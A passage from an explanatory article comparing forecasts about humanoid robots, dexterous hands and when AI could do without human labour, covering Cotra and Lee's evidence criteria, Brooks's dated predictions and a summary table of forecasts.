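To decide whether to change her forecast, Cotra wants to see graphs of humanoid production and of how quickly robot hands improve, and a map of the work people still do in making chips, power and robots. She would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robot software stagnated for two or three years. Lee would forecast an earlier date if robots quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands were still poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If other robots improved but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remained essential.

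Events in 2026 partly support Cotra's view. Robot software has not stagnated, and manufacturers are on course to make about three times as many humanoids as in 2025. But most buyers still want them for entertainment, research or collecting data. Lee's signs also include cost and repairability, which shipment figures don't measure. The map of human work that Cotra wants would be better evidence than shipment figures or Lee's other signs, because it would show whether machines were replacing the people AI depends on.

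### Brooks's dated predictions

In January 2018 Brooks published a list of narrower, dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. He expected that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not be demonstrated in a laboratory before 2026 or become an affordable product before 2035.

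Anyone can compare these dates with what happened, which makes them more useful than a general warning that robots are difficult. However, Brooks scores the list himself, and some of the wording leaves room for judgment. For example, Chinese companies already sell robot hands that can move as freely as human ones. Someone could argue that dexterous hands arrived early if "dexterous" describes the mechanism, but they clearly haven't arrived if it means that a robot can use them as well as a person.

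The homes prediction has a similar problem. Figure's robot worked in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, the first year Brooks allowed for a demonstration. But it did only three chores and didn't have to show that it could climb stairs, so a judge could reasonably decide either that the predicted demonstration had happened or that it hadn't.

A prediction that good hands will appear "no earlier than 2030" would be correct whether they appeared in 2031 or never. It therefore can't show that Brooks is too pessimistic, only whether optimists expect good hands too soon. The hoped-for date of 2040 is a better test of Brooks's pessimism. An independent judge and a fixed list of tasks, such as Holson's Olympics, would make the hands prediction much easier to score.

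### The forecasts side by side

Dates in the table are medians unless it says otherwise.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Robots required? | Date or probability | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | No | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
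| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | No | September 2027 | Mid to late 2026 |
| LEAP panel | AI better than top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | No | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI | Yes, for one demonstration | November 2030 | Mid to late 2026 |
| Metaculus | Robots on sale that can build a personal computer | Yes | August 2030 | Mid-2026 |
| Levine | A robot that runs a house as well as a housekeeper | Yes | About 2030 | September 2025 |
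| Metaculus | A reliable, general household robot | Yes | April 2032 | Late 2025 |
| Metaculus | General-purpose robots that can build a small house | Yes | August 2032 | December 2026 |
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Yes | No earlier than 2030 | January 2018 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less | Yes, cheap and in large numbers | 0.4% by 2043 | 2023 |
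| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Yes, or other machines that replace human labour | More likely than not within 10 years | 2026 |
| Timothy B. Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Yes, or other machines that replace human labour | Less than 10% within 20 years; median 50 years | 2026 |
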